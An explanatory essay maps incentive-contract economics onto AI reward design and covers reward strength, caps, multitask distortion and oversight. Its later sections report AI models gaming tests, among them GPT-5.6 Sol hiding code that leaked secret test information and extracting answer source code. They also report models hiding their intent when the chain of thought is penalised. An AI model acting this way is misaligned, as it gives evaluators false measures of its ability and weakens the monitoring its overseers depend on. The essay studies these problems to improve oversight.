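### Reward as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the boat race to argue that a reward resembles an incomplete contract. Nobody can write a contract that specifies what the agent receives in every possible situation, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify every fact. A reward designer likewise overlooks situations, limits the engineering effort, and has some goals that nobody knows how to turn into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that she should expect her reward to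 be wrong somewhere and look for the best imperfect one, as economists do with contracts.

Some remedies from incentive pay also apply to AI systems. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers, so the designer may do better to weaken the reward for speed, just as a school may do better to tie less of teachers' pay to test scores.

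Another remedy is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of her decisions, as a franchisee does. For a system that labels photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that also depends on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. This would match the company's interests more closely. But a single label hardly affects any of these, so the reward would give the training algorithm very little information about which labels were good.

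Human contracts also rely on unwritten terms. A worker who earns a fee for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, because she expects to pay for the damage or lose her reputation if she breaks it. A robot rewarded the same way will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers will have to build systems that can work out such implied terms.

They also point out that a human agent has her own interests before she signs a contract, whereas the designer gives an AI system its goal without negotiating terms with it. In principle, the designer and the system share the same goal, and a conflict arises only because the reward differs from what the designer values.

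### What limits the strength of a reward

Developers usually start from a *base model* that can already produce sensible text. They want training to increase the reward without moving the model so far that it loses this ability. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. A common aim of training is to maximise

average reward − τ × (distance from the base model).

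The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, so we can treat 1/τ as the strength of the reward, corresponding to the pay-performance sensitivity, b.

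| In a pay contract | In training |
|---|---|
| Pay, which the company has to fund | Reward, a number that costs no more when it is larger |
| The agent can refuse the job | The system cannot |
| The burden of effort | The penalty for moving away from the base model |
| Pay-performance sensitivity (b) | Strength of the reward (1/τ) |
| A floor on pay | No floor, unless the designer sets one |

Most of the earlier reasons for keeping b low don't apply in training. A company had to pay a risk-averse executive extra for bearing risk, and under limited liability, stronger incentives left her a larger rent. The designer of an AI system pays neither the risk premium nor the rent. A noisy reward still raises the computing bill, because it takes more attempts to find out which answers are good, but a strong reward costs no more than a weak one.

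Gaming still occurs. Suppose the base model gives a gamed answer 1% of the time, and that a gamed answer gets 1 more unit of reward than an honest one.

| τ | Strength (1/τ) | Share of gamed answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.6% |

A designer who tested only the weakest reward might conclude that gaming was a minor nuisance.

In the model where a report is part work and part falsification, the company limited b because it had to compensate the executive for the burden of falsifying. The designer of an AI system has a different reason to limit b, which is that each gamed answer replaces one that might have been good.

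Suppose the base model gives poor answers 89% of the time, good ones 10% and gamed ones 1%. Poor answers get a reward of 0, good ones 1 and gamed ones 1.5, but only good answers have any value.

| Strength (1/τ) | Poor | Good | Gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 3.45 | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| 5 | 3% | 44% | 53% |
| 10 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

Strengthening the reward at first mainly replaces poor answers with good ones, but beyond a strength of about 3.45 it mainly replaces good answers with gamed ones. The average reward rises throughout, so a designer who monitors only the reward can't detect the change.

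Audits allow her to use a stronger reward. If an audit catches a fifth of the gamed answers and gives them a reward of zero, the average reward for a gamed answer is 1.2. The best strength rises to about 5.1, and 75% of answers are then good. If the audit catches more than a third, the average reward for a gamed answer is lower than for a good one, and in this example no strength is too high. Audits and strong incentives are complements here, just as controls that make accounts harder to falsify complement strong incentive pay.

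Because the reward has no floor, Becker's case for rare audits and large fines also applies again. Nobody can collect a huge fine from an executive with little money, but a designer can simply set a penalty of 100. Auditing 1% of gamed answers would then lower their average reward from 1.5 to about 0.5. But the formula describes the end of training, and the algorithm learns only from attempts already made. At the start, when 1% of answers are gamed and the designer audits 1% of those, only one attempt in 10,000 is penalised. A heavy penalty also does nothing about gaming that the audit cannot recognise.

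### Bounded rewards and a threshold

A reward can also be too weak. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, consider a base model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses these values as rewards, with τ = 1, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise this to 69%, and raise the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69. The best reward therefore exaggerates the user's preferences to counter the base model's bias towards left-leaning answers.

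Wang and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The designer chooses a reward between 0 and a limit B, and the model responds according to the formula above. To find the best reward, consider a small increase in the reward for one answer y. It changes the user's average value at the rate

π(y) × (u(y) − ū)/τ,

where u(y) is the value of that answer and ū is the current average. The increase helps if the answer is better than average and hurts if it is worse. The designer should therefore give B to every answer above some threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold has to equal the average value that these rewards themselves produce. In the political example, with B = 3, it is 1.69.

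A larger limit raises the threshold. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the base model gives them with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%. If B/τ = 1, the average value is 0.81, so the middle answer earns the full reward. If B/τ = 3, the average is 1.48, so the middle answer earns nothing.

This is a lump-sum bonus for reaching a target, so a tiny change near the target can win or lose the whole bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the step with a smooth curve.

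They tested the curve on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, by using a reward model to steer each model's choice of words as it wrote, without retraining it. In all six comparisons they report, the curve produced a higher average reward than the original reward model or either of two simpler adjustments. In one comparison, the average was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with the original reward model and 3.33 with the curve.

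Those averages come from the reward model that guided the writing, so gaming could have inflated them. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of answers. It judged the new method's answers at least as good as those produced with the original reward in 67% of cases on average, with a range from 59% to 75%. Because ties count in the new method's favour, a method no better than the original would also score above 50%, so the real advantage is smaller than 67% suggests.

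Another of their experiments tests the cap on rewards more directly. As they increased the strength of an uncapped reward from 0.5 to 2, the average reward rose, but the share of steered answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's eventually fell below 40%. When the reward for each step was capped at 2, the average reward was lower, but this decline did not occur. This matches the table of poor, good and gamed answers, in which the reward keeps rising after their quality begins to fall.

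A cap limits how much more common training can make any answer. With B/τ = 2, an answer that the base model gives 1% of the time can rise to at most 6.9%. The limit applies both to gamed answers and to rare but excellent ones.

The theory does not determine how large the cap B should be. Wang and colleagues assume that the designer knows what each answer is worth to the user, but a designer who knew that could refuse to reward gamed answers. They add the cap because earlier work found that it reduces gaming, and they choose its size by experiment. They leave tests of the method during training to later research.

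### When the reward leaves something out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the stronger claim that gaming is unavoidable whenever an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality. In their adaptation of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, a piece of work has N aspects of quality, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation covers K of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each.

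Let wᵢ be the value of aspect i to the designer and rᵢ its weight in the reward. The system behaves as if the aspect had the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not.

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the reward drives behaviour rather than the designer's own goal. Wang and Huang prove that every aspect outside the evaluation gets less effort than the designer would like. Those aspects have the lowest weights relative to their true value, and because the budget is fixed, effort shifts to other aspects.

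The proof is correct for this model, but the model is narrower than the claim. It assumes that the evaluation covers some aspects of the work separately and that the others never affect the reward. This excludes a grader that gives a single score equal to the designer's true objective, w₁q₁ + … + w_Nq_N, where qᵢ is the quality of aspect i. A system that maximises this score does exactly what the designer wants, even though the evaluation has one dimension and the work has many.

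Wang and Huang argue that a single score loses the most information and controls effort in only one direction. But one direction is enough if it is the right one, as the congruity results showed. The distortion arises because the reward omits or misweights something, and counting the reward's dimensions cannot show whether it does. Real graders probably do omit things, but each grader has to be checked.

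Wang and Huang also propose a *distortion index*, which designers could calculate before they release a system. It is the ratio of the weight that drives the system's behaviour to the true weight. They say that, for aspects the evaluation covers, an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 means too little. The next table shows a test of this with λ = 0.5 and quality equal to the square root of effort, so that effort is proportional to the square of the weight that drives behaviour.

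| Aspect | True weight | Reward weight | Index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 33% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 33% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1 | Not covered | 0.5 | 33% | 0.9% |

The second aspect has an index above 1 but gets about a sixth of the effort it should, while the first aspect has a much higher index and takes nearly the whole budget. The rule can also fail in the other direction. With reward weights of 0.5 and 0.6 on the first two aspects, the first has an index of 0.75 but gets 39% of the effort, which is too much.

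The index is still useful for comparing aspects. In this example, the ratio of actual to ideal effort is proportional to the square of the index, so the aspect with the highest index always gets the most effort relative to its ideal. With the other two indices unchanged, the second aspect would have needed an index of about 3.6 to get its ideal third of the effort. Wang and Huang's main illustration also depends only on a comparison. If human raters reward pleasant answers too generously relative to accurate ones, a model trained on their ratings will put too much effort into pleasing people.

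### More tools, less coverage

Many AI systems can now use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds an aspect of quality and that many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the system uses search results properly in a calculation. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the evaluation will cover a shrinking share of these aspects.

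They conclude that gaming becomes worse without limit. This conclusion requires the loss to grow as coverage shrinks, which they do not prove and which can be false in their own model. With no evaluation, for example, the system's weights would all be 1 − λ times the true ones, so it would divide its effort ideally.

The table shows how much of the ideal value the designer loses when the evaluation covers one aspect, every true weight and the single reward weight equal 1, and quality is again the square root of effort.

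| Number of aspects | Share covered | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 5.7% | 31% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.5% | 42% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 23% |

The loss eventually falls because the system's objective partly matches the designer's. The system spreads the rest of its effort evenly over the aspects outside the evaluation, and as the number of these aspects grows, the one favoured aspect takes a smaller share of the total. At λ = 0.9, where the reward dominates, the loss first rises. More tools can therefore make distortion worse or better, depending on how strongly the reward influences the system's behaviour.

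Wang and Huang also argue that designers gain more from wider coverage when the system shares more of their goal. They give an intuition for this but no proof.

Wang and Huang's final section concerns systems that interfere with the evaluation itself, and they label its claims as conjectures. A system of low capability would spend all its effort on the work. Above some threshold of capability, extra work would add so little that the system would gain more by making its output harder to evaluate. If the change were sharp enough, a more capable system would leave the designer worse off over some range of capability. The argument assumes that more capable systems are harder to evaluate, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that they have not shown that interfering, once worthwhile, stays worthwhile as capability rises.

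Their proofs therefore cover only distortion, and their claims about manipulation are conjectures. Tools may matter more for manipulation, since a system that can open files and run programs may be able to find the answers to its own test.

### Cheating on a test of ability

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that some of the company's models subverted the tests in coding tasks instead of completing the tasks. Its more capable models were better at exploiting flaws in tasks and rewards. This fits Wang and Huang's conjecture that greater capability favours manipulation, though it does not show a threshold.

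Gaming also makes it hard to find out what a system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task rules out. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

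The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

An invented example shows why the differences are so large. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators exclude those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Because the threshold is 50%, tasks of this length fall outside the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

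None of the rules measures ability properly. A model that cheats on a task it could have solved gets no credit under the first rule, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The last rule measures how well the model can obtain a passing score. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, compared with 5 to 40 for the first.

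METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the figure of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot broke the vase because its reward contained no term about vases. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's strategies broke rules that the task did contain, so adding missing terms would not have been enough to prevent them. According to METR, the wording of the instructions and the surrounding software can also affect how often a model cheats. METR examined a finished model, so it could not trace the cheating to particular rewards in training.

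Su found almost no gaming in language models, but used short tasks and counted only false claims of success, whereas METR looked for any illegitimate way of passing a test. So a low rate of gaming on easy tasks is poor evidence about the rate on hard ones.

### Keeping the audit out of the reward

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and report signs of gaming. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes such monitoring as potentially far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs.

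Holmstrom's informativeness principle implies that a designer should include a model's chain of thought in the reward, since it reveals something about the model's actions that the answer alone does not. OpenAI recommends against this. Its 2025 work found that penalising a model for what its chain of thought contained did not stop most of the misbehaviour and could lead the model to hide its intent. Holmstrom's principle assumes that an agent can affect a signal only through effort, but a model can also change what it writes in its chain of thought while continuing to misbehave.

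In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the later stages of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before they continue it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders, which should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. A separate monitoring system should look for misbehaviour during training, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run.

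The reward and the audit thus use different information. This resembles Dye's suggestion that a company might publish one earnings figure for setting pay and another for investors.

Developers do not always keep monitoring separate from reward. OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, says that the evidence made the company less concerned about these incidents, but that enough pressure of this kind would in principle make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. OpenAI kept its policy of not grading the chain of thought. An outside review published by Redwood Research, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis.

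In training, the purpose of separating the grader from the monitor is to protect the evidence. Separating a compensation committee from an audit committee matters for a different reason in Laux and Laux's model, because directors who set pay can shift the work of monitoring to their colleagues. That reason does not apply to a grader, which does not choose the strength of the reward and has no workload to avoid.

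A company's audit committee reduces the inflated part of an executive's performance measure, and so reduces her pay, even if its members have no say in her contract. But a monitor whose findings never affect a model's reward doesn't penalize the model for gaming, so it cannot deter gaming directly. It helps only if people act on what it finds, for example by stopping the training run or fixing a task that rewards the wrong thing. Any deterrence has to come from the graders, which see only the model's answers and actions.

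Such repairs mean that the separation is never complete. If developers keep changing the training until the monitor reports nothing, the monitor's findings have influenced which behaviour survives. METR was therefore somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to detect and report it. It said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because the decline could mean either better behaviour or weaker detection. Researchers who study false accounts have the same difficulty when regulators catch fewer companies.

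A further limit is that the same company usually owns both the grader and the monitor, and it also wants to release the model. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader doesn't change that interest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This committee is closer to a company's audit committee than the monitor is, because its members can overrule managers.

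Outside evaluators are further removed from the developer, but the Gujarat experiment showed that an audit's reliability depends heavily on the auditor's independence from the company it audits. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information and changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
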